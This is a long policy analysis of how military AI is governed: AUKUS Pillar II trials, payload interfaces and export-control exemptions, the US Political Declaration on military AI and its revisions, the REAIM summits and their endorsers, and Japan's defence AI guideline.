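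On 13 September 2026 Excalibur, a 12-metre British drone submarine, fired an American Mk 48 torpedo on a test range in Scotland. *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland* (Allison, 2026) draws on the US Navy's account. The Mk 48 is a heavy torpedo that submarines normally carry to sink ships and other submarines. Engineers had to fit the two together mechanically, connect them electrically and get their software to communicate. *US Navy puts its Mk 48 torpedo on British robotic submarine* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the work as a seven-month test and gives the torpedo's weight as 3,700 pounds, or about 1.7 tonnes.

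The British Prime Minister's Office called this a "live firing" in *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026). That could be misleading, because the US Navy specified that the weapon was an exercise torpedo, which navies use for practice. The trial was a proof of concept for the connection between the weapon and the vehicle. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, said it supported a shared vision of "true interchangeability", which goes further than interoperability because it would let either navy's submarines fire the other's torpedoes.

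The next exercise, Maritime Big Play Pacific, took place around San Diego in October 2026. According to the Australian Defence Ministers' *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (2026), Australia had developed payloads, including supply caches, sea mines and small aerial drones, for three of its uncrewed vessels, and some of these would take part. The vessels were the underwater Ghost Shark and Speartooth and the surface vessel Bluebottle. Singsit (2026), in *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California*, reported during the exercise that it combined autonomous and crewed systems. Both accounts came out too early to include results.

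### One payload for three fleets

At a meeting in Singapore on 30 May 2026, the defence ministers announced Pillar II's first "signature project", which will develop payloads and supporting systems for the partners' undersea drones. According to the Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers' meeting held in Singapore* (2026), delivery is due to start in 2027. Richard Marles, Australia's defence minister, said at the meeting that all three countries would invest in the project, according to a transcript from the Defence Ministers (2026).

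The missions include guarding seabed cables and pipelines, surveillance, clearing mines and attacking ships. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) describes payloads that all the partners' undersea drones can carry, and Naval Technology reports a similar statement from the British defence ministry, which included weapons among the payloads.

A common interface, meaning an agreed set of fittings, plugs and software commands, could reduce the engineering work. Suppose the three navies have three types of undersea drone and want to use five payloads. Fitting each payload to each drone separately would take 15 jobs. With a common interface it would take eight, one for each drone and one for each payload, and a sixth payload would add one job instead of three. The actual saving would be smaller because some payloads, such as heavy torpedoes, won't fit in small drones.

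Common equipment also gives a country a reason to keep following a rule. Once a navy has bought dozens of drones built to an interface, changing it is expensive. US and Australian submarine crews already control their weapons with the same system, AN/BYG-1, which a joint American and Australian office developed. The US Navy demonstrated it to British sailors and companies in November 2025, according to NAVSEA's *U.S. Demonstrates Advanced Submarine Combat Control System Technology for UK Counterparts* (2026). The demonstration doesn't commit Britain to buying the system, but a standard might spread from two members to the third in this way.

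The three governments held their first AI trial 19 months after the AUKUS announcement, but took four years and eight months to agree on something to buy, in the first signature project. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project* notes criticism that Pillar II has progressed more slowly than the submarine programme. Shephard's *Five years on* noted in October 2026 that the governments had not yet said publicly what would follow that project.

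### Trade without a licence

The most precise rules to come out of AUKUS are about trade. American law normally requires a company to get a State Department licence before it exports military equipment or shares the technical details with a foreign engineer. This applied even to close allies, and Australian and British companies had complained about it for years.

On 1 September 2024 the State Department introduced an exemption for Australia and Britain. A transfer qualifies if it meets several conditions:

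- The American company is registered with the State Department and is not barred from exporting.
- The Australian or British recipient is an "authorised user", which its own government has vetted and the State Department has accepted.
- The goods or information stay within the three countries.
- The item isn't on a list of excluded technologies.

Companies must also keep records of what they transfer. Britain and Australia introduced matching arrangements for their own exports. The Australian government expected the American exemption to cover more than 70 per cent of the US defence exports to Australia that the State Department controls.

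The US Congress had made the exemption conditional on Australia and Britain having export controls comparable to America's. To meet this condition, Australia changed its law in 2024. It lifted permit requirements for trade with its two partners and created new offences for passing controlled technology to people from most other countries. An Australian laboratory could now work more freely with a British one, but had to be more careful about whom else it employed or consulted.

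These rules are the strongest evidence that AUKUS sets norms for its own members. They are binding, an auditor could check compliance, and one member changed its criminal law to obtain the benefits. Like the older export-control clubs, they limit who receives technology, but they do so by rewarding members.

The excluded list covers particular types of military equipment and know-how, not AI as a whole. A program to analyse sonar data might therefore move between authorised companies without a licence. The software that guides a long-range missile would still need one, because the exemption leaves out missiles and drones above the Missile Technology Control Regime's Category I threshold. Programs that use similar AI may therefore face different rules depending on the equipment they belong to. Much general-purpose AI falls outside the State Department's controls.

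In May 2026 the three defence ministers agreed to shorten the excluded list. The official account of the meeting doesn't name the technologies they want to remove, so it isn't clear how much the change would help AI developers.

### How companies take part

A company can enter Pillar II by winning an innovation challenge, in which governments describe a problem and pay for promising solutions. The first, in 2024, was about electronic warfare. A second, the Maritime Innovation Challenge, opened in 2025. *Australian firms win $4.3m in AUKUS undersea technology contracts* (Singsit, 2026) reports that three companies based in Australia received a combined A$6.2 million. In Britain, three domestic companies were among the winners that shared £3 million, according to *Cutting-edge underwater tech for AUKUS forces to be developed through landmark partnership* (Caithness Business, 2026).

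These are small amounts for defence contracts. The average Australian award was about A$2.1 million, enough to build and test a prototype but not to equip a navy. Australia is spending A$1.7 billion on its fleet of Ghost Sharks, about 270 times the total of the three Australian awards. It has budgeted up to A$5.8 billion over a decade for autonomous and uncrewed undersea warfare.

The companies that receive the most money will probably have the most influence over technical standards. Anduril, an American defence company, builds Ghost Shark at a factory in New South Wales. The maker of a vehicle knows best how its payload bay, power supply and software work, and a small company that wants to sell a sensor for it has to follow that design. If the three governments own the interface and make it available to every authorised company, they can buy payloads from whoever makes the best ones, but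 if a manufacturer owns it, that manufacturer may set the standard for its customers. The official accounts of the signature project don't specify which arrangement the partners have chosen.

Larger companies and trade associations can also make their case in the Advanced Capabilities Industry Forum, where they meet officials from the three countries. In May 2026 the ministers reaffirmed the forum's value. Members can tell officials which licensing rules cause delays, or which specifications nobody can meet at a reasonable price. This advice is useful, but officials still make the decisions, as Natorski also found in AI diplomacy.

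### The British and American partnership of September 2026

Britain and the United States have also started a smaller arrangement of their own. On 22 September 2026 the Prime Minister's Office publicised the Excalibur firing and announced the "launch of work" on an AI and autonomy partnership between the Ministry of Defence's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The two bodies are supposed to deliver "trusted, interoperable capabilities" faster and help Britain protect infrastructure, including sea lanes and airspace.

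The announcement doesn't define "trusted", which might refer to tests that both countries accept, or to little more than good relations between them. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) notes that the government had not published a detailed timetable, a spending commitment or a list of projects. For now the partnership is an agreement to cooperate, and it contains nothing that another country could adopt.

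The British announcement presents the partnership as building on AUKUS but names no Australian body as a participant. The partnership could still affect AUKUS. If the two governments agreed on software tests, Australia could adopt them, though it would have had no part in writing them.

### Where an interface becomes a rule on force

The public evidence that AUKUS sets standards for military AI is much stronger for how equipment fits together than for who may decide to use it. People often speak of AUKUS "setting standards" without distinguishing the two.

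| Subject | What a common standard would settle | Public evidence up to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI models and data | Whether one country's model can run on another's drone | The partners exchanged models during the April 2023 trial |
| Payload interfaces | Whether a weapon or sensor fits several vehicles | The Excalibur firing, and a project to deliver common payloads from 2027 |
| Test methods | Whether one country can rely on another's results | Joint trials under electronic attack, without a published pass mark |
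| Trade | Which companies may receive technology | Legal exemptions in force since 2024 |
| Authorisation of force | Who must approve an attack, and how closely | National policies, with no common rule in the official accounts of the 2026 ministers' meeting or signature project |

The partners may have secretly agreed on rules for authorising force, or they may have decided that each country should apply its own. National rules are workable when a British crew fires a British torpedo from a British submarine, but they are harder to apply when the parts, software and operators come from different countries.

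A crewed submarine can send commands to a Mk 48 torpedo through a thin wire that unspools behind it, so the crew can redirect the torpedo after launch. An uncrewed vehicle has no crew aboard to do this. Somebody on shore would need a link to the vehicle, and radio barely penetrates seawater. The navy might therefore have to decide before the vehicle leaves port what it may attack, where and for how long. Nobody had to make those decisions for the Excalibur trial.

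Sea mines are one of the Australian examples of a payload. Directive 3000.09 excludes mines, so its requirement for appropriate human judgment would not apply to a mine laid by an American undersea drone, although international humanitarian law would. Australia and Britain have their own legal reviews and policies, but a common payload could fall within one member's rules on autonomous weapons and outside another's.

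The technical interface could also settle part of the question, even if nobody calls it a rule on force. Suppose the partners design a payload that won't fire until the vehicle sends an electronic authorisation. The engineers must decide what the authorisation contains. It might identify one ship and expire after ten minutes, or permit attacks on any submarine in a large area for 12 hours. If the software has no field for identifying a single target, a navy that wants its officers to approve each attack will have to change the software or add another procedure. A country that bought the payload later would get the same authorisation format.

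In *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, the researcher Gerald Mako calls for the partners to agree on when autonomous systems may operate without direct human oversight. He wants the signature project to include these rules from the start, along with procedures to keep vehicles from interfering with one another and a rapid way to communicate after an incident. He worries that an undersea drone could misread a signal and provoke a reaction from another country's vessel before anyone could intervene. Investigators might then be unable to tell whether the action was deliberate.

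Mako also argues that Australia should write its own doctrine on meaningful human control, stating at which points a person must intervene in practice. This would help it negotiate, because a country that has already decided what it requires can ask for it while engineers are still designing the system, when it is easier to change.

The partners might not want a detailed common rule because it could show an enemy how to exploit delays in approving an attack. It might also bind the United States, which has consistently resisted a fixed level of human control, to a stricter policy than its own. The partners could avoid the first problem by publishing only the minimum requirements and keeping the operational details secret. The second is a real disagreement that working together on payloads won't resolve.

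Despite their joint trials, the three countries take different approaches to approving the software of autonomous systems, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs, which adds that this field is less developed at sea than in aviation. Mako warns that suppliers may update AI components faster than governments can validate them. The partners may also hold different sensor data, some of it classified, so their systems could behave differently in the same conditions. He thinks interoperability could cause friction unless the partners align their tests.

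Pillar II would be a good place to try recognizing one another's software tests, an idea the Pentagon has discussed with NATO. The three partners already share a lot of secret intelligence, so if they can't agree on when to accept each other's tests, a larger alliance is unlikely to.

### Whether trials lead to equipment

The most recent criticism of Pillar II is about delivery. In *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver*, published on 3 December 2026 by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, Bryce Barros warns that successful experiments don't by themselves get equipment to the armed forces. Unless the results inform decisions about what to develop and buy, he argues, Pillar II could keep its participants busy but deliver little. He adds that this would make it harder to sustain political support for AUKUS, since the main results of the submarine programme are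 still years away.

Barros proposes that the partners start with an operational problem they share instead of a technology they like. They would first ask whether existing equipment, a change of tactics or better interoperability could solve it, and experiment only on what remained. He would measure success by how well a system meets the agreed requirement and how long it takes to get from the agreed need to first use, not just by the number of demonstrations.

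The signature project could look fast or slow by his second measure, depending on when the partners recognised the need. If they agreed on it in May 2026 and deliver in 2027, they will have taken 7 to 19 months. But they had spent about three years testing payloads at earlier exercises, so the need was probably clear well before the announcement. Shephard also describes the deliveries due from 2027 as "national systems". The three navies might therefore start with separate products and make them compatible later, which would be a weaker result than buying one payload together.

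Joint trials alone don't establish a norm. If engineers exchange models on a test range and then return to using incompatible systems, they have shown that a common practice is possible, but the armed forces haven't adopted it. The P-8A software and a payload in service would be better evidence of adoption than another exercise.

The defence of Pillar II is that the partners first had to build the mechanisms for cooperation. Charles Edel (2026) makes a similar point about AUKUS as a whole in *AUKUS Turns Five*, crediting the partnership with building the "scaffolding" for deterrence and arguing that it must now prove that the scaffolding can bear weight. ASPI also recognises the value of the mechanisms the partners have established, so the two assessments differ less than they might seem to.

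This defence is convincing for trade. A company can't routinely improve a partner's weapon if it needs a new licence for each technical conversation, and the exemption took years of legislation. The defence is less convincing for tests and rules on force. The partners exchanged AI models in April 2023, more than a year before the exemption began, so they could have started work on common test methods then. They could also agree on who should authorise the use of a drone's weapons before the drone enters service, which would save them from redesigning it.

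AUKUS has survived changes of government in all three countries and a review by the second Trump administration in 2025. The partnership and its trade rules are still in place, but the members haven't published a common limit on autonomous weapons, so nobody can tell yet whether they would keep to one when doing so put them at a disadvantage.

### Japan and other outsiders

Japan is the country outside AUKUS most likely to adopt its practices. In April 2024 the three defence ministers said they were considering working with Japan on Pillar II projects. They later identified maritime autonomy as a possible area for this work, and Japan sent observers to the exercise at Jervis Bay that October. The partners also consulted Canada, New Zealand and South Korea about taking part in Pillar II.

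Observing an AUKUS exercise doesn't show that Japan has adopted its methods. Better evidence would be a Japanese drone built to the AUKUS payload interface, or a decision by Tokyo to accept an AUKUS test in place of its own. The public record doesn't clearly show that Japan has done either.

In 2024 Japan passed a law that created security clearances for people who handle sensitive economic information. Some supporters argued that it would make joint projects with allies easier, and it could have helped Japan meet AUKUS's conditions. Japan had other reasons to pass it, including worries about Chinese espionage and its companies' wish to compete for sensitive foreign contracts.

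The trade exemption makes Japanese participation harder. A British company can share many designs with an Australian authorised user without a licence, but if a Japanese engineer joins the project, the partners may need separate permission to show that engineer the same files. The partners could extend the exemption to Japan, but this would probably require American legislation and Japanese controls that Washington considered comparable to its own. They could also invite Japan into one project at a time and license only what that project needed.

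Sales may work better. If Anduril sold Ghost Shark to Japan with the common payload interface already installed, Japanese suppliers would have a commercial reason to build sensors that fit it. The partners would then extend a de facto standard without admitting a new member. Japan would also receive whatever method of authorising weapons the designers had built into the interface, and it could ask for changes only as a customer.

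## The US-led Political Declaration and the REAIM summits, from 2023

On 16 February 2023, the US State Department released the first version of its Political Declaration on military AI at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. The declaration is short and non-binding, and the United States invited other governments to endorse it. This approach was more open than that of AUKUS, whose practices outside governments can adopt mainly by buying the group's equipment.

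The summit issued its own text, the Call to Action, which invited states to write national strategies and principles for military AI and to keep discussing it with companies, academics and campaigners. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note from the American Society of International Law, 57 governments endorsed the Call to Action, including the United States and China. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not endorse it, and the organisers had not invited Russia. The American declaration was more demanding, with twelve practices for armed forces to follow, and by late October no other government had publicly endorsed it.

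Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons criticized the Declaration harshly. Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) ranked its commitments among the weakest that any state had proposed in the UN talks, because they included no new international rules. The Arms Control Association was less critical, calling the plan "constructive but inadequate" in the title of its February 2023 press release. Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, defended the Declaration for covering all military AI, whereas the UN talks concerned only lethal autonomous weapons.

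### The ten measures

The final version of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which other governments endorsed, dates from November 2023. Its ten measures apply to everything from weapons to payroll software. Steene and Jenks (2023) went through them one by one in a commentary of the same name. Only Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, had helped develop the Declaration. Jenks was a legal adviser to the US Army.

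Under the first measure, states should make sure that their armed forces adopt and implement the principles. Under another, they should take steps such as legal reviews to keep their use of AI within international law, and should consider how AI could help to protect civilians. Under a third, senior officials should oversee any AI with "high-consequence applications". Steene and Jenks give the Pentagon's two-stage review of autonomous weapons as an example of this oversight, although the measure also covers AI that isn't part of a weapon.

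Staff should exercise "appropriate care" when they develop or use AI. Anyone who operates a system or approves its use should have enough training to understand its limitations. The training should also reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without thinking about it.

Four measures deal with how armed forces build and test their systems. Each system should have explicit, well-defined uses. Paul Dean, a U.S. State Department official, explained in the department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024) that Washington didn't want armed forces to buy an AI application and then use it for something its designers never intended. Testing should cover the defined uses throughout the system's life, and if the system keeps learning, the force should check that its safety features still work. Defence staff should be able to understand and audit the developers'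 methods, data sources and documents.

Under the Declaration, states should also minimise unintended bias. The commitment covers only unintended bias because some bias is deliberate. For example, an army that needs more air defence officers might want its promotion software to favour them (adapted from Steene and Jenks).

The remaining measure is to have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Some safeguards can be automatic. Steene and Jenks mention the self-destruct systems on space rockets, which react much faster than a person watching the launch could.

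Almost nobody outside a defence ministry could check whether it follows these measures. Steene and Jenks say that the auditing measure is not meant to let outsiders examine a country's systems. The endorsing states promised to "release appropriate information" about implementation, but the Declaration sets no deadline or format. A parliament or a foreign government could tell whether a state had published anything, though it could learn little about whether the state's tests were rigorous or its officers well trained.

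### What changed between the two versions

Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists the twelve points of the February text, so readers can see what had changed by November.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Human control over all actions critical to decisions on their use | Removed |
| Human judgment | "Appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Appropriate care" |
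| Switching systems off | Designers should build in the ability to deactivate a system | An example of an "appropriate" safeguard |
| Exports | Future talks should include how to apply the practices to exports of military AI | Removed |
| Publication | States should publish their principles | States will release "appropriate information" on implementation |
| Auditing | Methods and data sources should be auditable | They should be transparent too, but to the state's own defence staff |
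| Automation bias | Not mentioned | Training should reduce it |
| Protection of civilians | Covered only through existing law | States should also consider using AI to improve it |

Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, judged the changes to be either improvements or very minor, apart from the nuclear point. That seems too generous. The February text called for the ability to deactivate every system, while the November text leaves each state to decide which safeguards are appropriate. The point about exports would have extended the Declaration to what buyers do with the technology. The drafters did keep the promise to continue discussions, which Depp thought they had abandoned, but moved it from the numbered points to the closing commitments.

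The November text also dropped the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment, which is used in Directive 3000.09. The idea survived in a weaker form, as a reference to "context-informed judgments" in the measure on training. It isn't clear who wanted the change. The omission suggests that the phrase had not become an international norm, since one would expect to find such a norm in a declaration that the United States drafted for friendly states.

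Other American wording survived. Steene and Jenks trace the measure on bias to the Pentagon's ethical principles of 2020, and note that it closely resembles NATO's version. The revision replaced the Pentagon's "deliberate" with NATO's "proactive".

### The nuclear commitment

The February text said that states should maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made this promise in July 2022, in a working paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The wording covers the final order to launch, and would also apply to an early-warning program used to tell a president whether missiles are on their way.

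There are two explanations for its removal. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, cite a US official's remark that consultations with allies had shown the subject needed "much more discussion". Depp writes, more specifically, that many signatories didn't want to make nuclear weapons seem legitimate by agreeing on how states should control them. The two accounts are compatible, and Depp's fits the list of endorsers, which includes Austria and Ireland, both members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons. These governments presumably didn't want AI to launch missiles, but objected to what their signature might imply about the missiles themselves.

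The commitment reappeared in September 2024, in the Blueprint for Action from the second REAIM summit, in Seoul. According to a summary by Vision IAS (2024), an Indian education company, the Blueprint added that the commitment was "without prejudice" to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons. This addition may have answered the earlier objection. More than 60 countries endorsed the Blueprint, including four with nuclear weapons: France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

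China did not endorse the Blueprint for Action from the 2024 Seoul summit, and Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* gives the nuclear wording as the main reason. Yet two months later Presidents Xi and Biden jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was narrower because it covered the decision but not the actions that inform it, which may have mattered to Beijing. Russia has since moved partway toward the same position. Its report to the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, said that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces.

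The commitment to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons is perhaps the closest thing to a shared norm on military AI among the largest nuclear powers. The United States, Britain and France first wrote it down together. The Political Declaration was supposed to extend it to more states, but the three states' allies removed it from the text, and the Declaration contributed little to the norm.

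### Who endorsed the Declaration

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the declaration's first 31 endorsers in London on 1 November 2023. A statement of 13 November from the U.S. State Department (2023) names 45 states besides the United States, for a total of 46. The total reached 47 that month, according to the Potomac Officers Club, a networking group for defence contractors. It was 49 by January 2024 and 54 by March. The last known total is 58, from a State Department list of 27 November 2024.

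Of the 46 states that had endorsed the Declaration by mid-November 2023, 29 belonged to NATO, whose own principles already covered most of the same ground, so endorsing it committed them to little new. The other 17 are better evidence of wider adoption. They included close US partners such as Australia, Japan and South Korea, but also Armenia, Liberia, Libya, Malawi, Morocco and Singapore. Dean said in May 2024 that the endorsers came from every regional group at the United Nations and were at different stages in their use of military AI. For some of the smaller states, the measures applied mostly to systems they had not yet bought.

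France and Turkey, which were missing from the initial list of countries endorsing the 2016 drone declaration, endorsed the Political Declaration. China, Russia, India, Israel and Pakistan did not. In March 2024 Depp noted that Norway, a NATO member, and the Philippines, where the United States might want to base autonomous systems, had not endorsed it either. He urged Washington to prioritize undecided countries, because a text endorsed only by those who already agree with it "is simply writing down an existing norm".

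Kahn described the Declaration as a confidence-building measure, an arrangement in which states share information to reduce the risk of misreading one another. Her Cold War examples include the hotline between Washington and Moscow and the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. Those arrangements worked between adversaries, who had the most reason to fear a misunderstanding. The Declaration could help Portugal understand how Canada tests its software, but the two countries were never in danger of going to war by accident. Kahn called the Declaration a first step and wanted further agreements alongside it.

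### The plenary of March 2024

The endorsing states held their first meeting near Washington on 19 and 20 March 2024. Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) counts 161 participants from 60 countries. Forty-six of those countries had endorsed the Declaration and 14 came as observers, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push*.

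They divided nine of the ten measures among three working groups:

- The United States and Bahrain led the group on assurance, which covered well-defined uses, testing and safeguards.
- Canada and Portugal led the group on accountability, which covered training, auditable documents and appropriate care.
- Austria led the group on oversight, which covered legal reviews, supervision by senior officials and unintended bias.

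Madeline Mortelmans, a Pentagon official, said the United States had chosen the technical subjects because it had the most to offer there. She and her State Department counterpart, Mallory Stewart, stressed that the United States wasn't imposing its own standards and could learn from others, including Ukraine. But the agenda drew heavily on Pentagon practice. Matthew Johnson, who later adapted the Pentagon's responsible AI toolkit for NATO, presented the toolkit to the delegates and said allies had welcomed it.

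This could have turned general principles into shared practice. A defence ministry with few specialists, for example, could have taken the American checklist, removed what didn't apply and started using it. The groups were supposed to work for a year and report to a second meeting in 2025, but they don't appear to have published anything, and there is no public sign that the meeting took place.

### Whether a text with 58 endorsers is minilateral

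The Declaration was open to any state and had more endorsers than NATO has members, so by numbers alone it was not minilateral. Dean said it was meant to reflect "a genuine international consensus".

The drafting looks more like the work of a small group. American officials wrote the first version alone and revised it in private with allies and partners. Those governments had real influence, as the removal of the nuclear commitment shows. The states that joined after the November launch had no say in the wording. In theory they could have changed it later through the working groups, since the endorsers had promised to "refine these measures or establish additional measures".

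The United States also ran the process. It kept the list of endorsers, hosted the meeting and set much of the agenda. Stewart presented the limited format as an advantage because governments could discuss their difficulties privately, without the activists who attend REAIM or the range of subjects that the United Nations has to cover. Having a single organiser made the Declaration quick to launch, and it went from a draft with no other supporters to 31 endorsers in less than nine months. It also meant that one US election could stop the process, despite the Declaration's wide membership.

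### The halt in 2025

Just Security reports that the process stopped after the change of US administration in 2025. The first Trump administration had adopted the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, from which much of the Declaration derives, but the second has shown little interest in international norms for military AI. It voted against the General Assembly's resolution on the subject in 2025, and the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 barely mentions responsible AI.

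It is unclear how the US government now regards the Declaration. The administration doesn't seem to have renounced it publicly, and a non-binding text needs no formal withdrawal. No other state is known to have taken over the working groups, though Austria, Canada and Portugal would have been natural candidates. In February 2026 Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, still suggested that REAIM could absorb some of the Declaration's work, which implies that nobody had taken over that work by then.

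The Declaration therefore had little staying power, for the same reason as the 2016 drone declaration. Both depended on a US administration that left office before the follow-up work was finished. Some endorsers may still apply the measures at home, but they have published little about doing so, and the meetings where other governments could have asked them about it have ended.

### Three summits and three texts

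The REAIM summits continued, and each produced a longer and more practical text than the last. The table sets them beside the Declaration.

| Text | Date | Endorsing states | United States | China | Human control of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague | February 2023 | 57 | Yes | Yes | Not included |
| Political Declaration, final version | November 2023 | 46, rising to 58 in a year | Yes | No | Removed |
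| Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No | Included |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña | February 2026 | 35, rising to 45 | No | No | Not included |

The Blueprint has 20 points on AI's effect on international security, on responsible use and on future governance. Just Security found that it gave little detail on how to put these points into practice. The Dutch government had meanwhile set up an expert body, the Global Commission on REAIM, which published its recommendations in September 2025. Spain hosted the third summit on 4 and 5 February 2026, several months later than planned.

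*Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026) invites states and others to take practical steps, including recording a system's history from design to retirement, reporting incidents, linking each system to the uses for which it passed its tests, and giving staff time to become familiar with it before operations. According to its paragraph on AI that advises commanders, such systems should support human judgment, not replace it, and the right degree of human involvement depends partly on the operator's training and fatigue. An analyst with 18 seconds to check each marked vehicle, as in the earlier example, would have reason to cite that paragraph.

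Pathways to Action is somewhat easier to check than its predecessors. For instance, outsiders could easily find out whether a defence ministry had appointed a chief responsible AI officer. But the text only encourages states to appoint one. Many of the other steps begin with words such as "consider" or "promote", and information sharing is voluntary and subject to national security.

The text also leaves out the Global Commission's most ambitious ideas. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, found that the text reflects only two of the commission's five core recommendations. The other three are a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a network of experts to help countries that lack them.

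### Why fewer states endorsed in 2026

On the last day of the Spanish summit, 35 of the 85 states attending endorsed Pathways to Action. That figure is out of date, though news reports and commentators still repeat it. RSIS counted 40 endorsers on 26 February, and a later, undated list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45. The Spanish list includes South Korea, which co-founded the summits, though accounts have differed on whether it endorsed the document. About 60 states had endorsed the Blueprint, so support fell by about a quarter, rather than by two-fifths as in the first count.

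Pathways to Action was the first REAIM text that neither the United States nor China endorsed. It has no nuclear wording, so such wording can't explain why China didn't endorse the text this time. Both countries still attended the summit, but with much smaller delegations than in Seoul, according to Horowitz and Kahn.

Delegates gave Reuters several reasons for the lower number, reported in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Some governments hesitated because of tension between the United States and its European allies. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, said some were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. This fits the UN talks, where vaguer texts attract more support. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, spoke of a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each country might accept limits if its adversaries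 did but fears being the only one to hold back. The dilemma is less sharp here because the text imposes no real limits, and a government that endorses it could reverse any concession the next day.

The lists give some support to the first explanation. Twelve of the 46 states that had endorsed the Declaration by mid-November 2023 are missing from the Spanish list. Besides the United States, they include Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which border Russia and rely heavily on American protection. These three may not have wanted to endorse a text that Washington had declined. They may also have wanted to avoid limiting their options against Russia, or may not have finished their internal approvals.

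The Spanish list also includes eleven states that had not endorsed the Declaration by mid-November 2023. Among them are Norway and the Philippines, the two countries that Depp had wanted the United States to win over, as well as Chile, Ghana, Kenya and Pakistan. Ukraine endorsed the text too, while fighting a war in which both sides use AI.

RSIS rejects another explanation, that states had shifted their attention to the General Assembly. REAIM's founders proposed the resolutions there to bring the summits' ideas to more countries. But a government could still have thought it didn't need to endorse a summit text when a UN discussion open to everyone was due four months later.

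### The case for middle powers

Horowitz and Kahn argue that middle powers, states with some diplomatic and military weight but far less than the United States or China, should continue REAIM on their own. Such countries started it and have hosted every summit. Horowitz and Kahn think armed forces mainly want to know how to use AI safely and effectively, and don't learn this from the UN talks, which diplomats lead and which focus on restrictions. REAIM brings armed forces and diplomats together. It could also take on the Declaration's work of helping less experienced forces. Horowitz and Kahn would always invite the United States and China but wouldn't worry about how much they took part. They accept that this makes a broad consensus less likely, but think it would be a mistake to wait for Washington to settle on a new approach.

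In *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, Hiebert expects the great powers to ignore any rules for now. He argues that middle powers should still write a code of conduct for autonomous weapons and preserve it until the great powers see its value.

The main doubt is whether others would follow the endorsing states. Shortly before the Spanish summit, Just Security wrote that no major military power was still strongly engaged in the process, which made a norm cascade even harder to achieve. Much of the world's AI also comes from the United States, so the endorsing states would be writing rules for technology they often buy from American companies.

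REAIM's 45 endorsers include some major military powers, among them Britain, France and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons, and Turkey, the leading seller of armed drones. If Turkey required its manufacturers to keep the records that Pathways to Action describes, their customers in dozens of countries could ask to see them. There is no public evidence that Turkey has required this.

The absence of the great powers also matters more for some tasks than for others. Ghana can learn from the Netherlands how to test a surveillance program without China taking part. But Pathways to Action also proposes crisis-communication arrangements to prevent unintended escalation, and these are useful mainly between states that might fight each other. Middle powers could set them up with their own rivals, as Pakistan might with India, but they can't do so for the United States and China.

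Practical help also costs money, because someone has to write the guidance, run the courses and answer questions between summits. The endorsing states left both the permanent forum and the expert network out of their text, and RSIS thinks they were wary of paying for new bodies. RSIS also doubts the value of another outcome document and wants any further summit to focus on putting safeguards into practice. When the third summit ended, no country had offered to host a fourth.

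## Adoption by other states and practice in war, from 2022

If the NATO and US texts have become norms for others, some trace of them should appear in defence ministries' rules for their own staff and in how armed forces fight.

### Japan's guideline

Japan has borrowed more openly than any other state examined here. The Ministry of Defense's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025) applies to defence equipment that contains AI, from first concept to finished prototype. It reprints all ten measures of the Political Declaration and describes the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles. An appendix suggests 14 tools from the Pentagon's responsible AI toolkit that project teams could use to check their work.

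The guideline also rules out lethal weapons that operate "completely without human involvement". Its test for this combines two phrases. The first, "appropriate level of human judgment", is closer to Directive 3000.09 than to the final Declaration, which had dropped that wording. The second, "responsible chain of human command and control", matches a principle that the GGE agreed in Geneva.

Japan added a procedure that the Declaration lacks. Officials first ask whether the AI's output affects anything destructive in the system. If it does, a panel that includes legal experts reviews the concept before the project starts, and the ministry cancels any project that fails this review. Projects that pass undergo technical reviews at several points, including before testing and before operational use.

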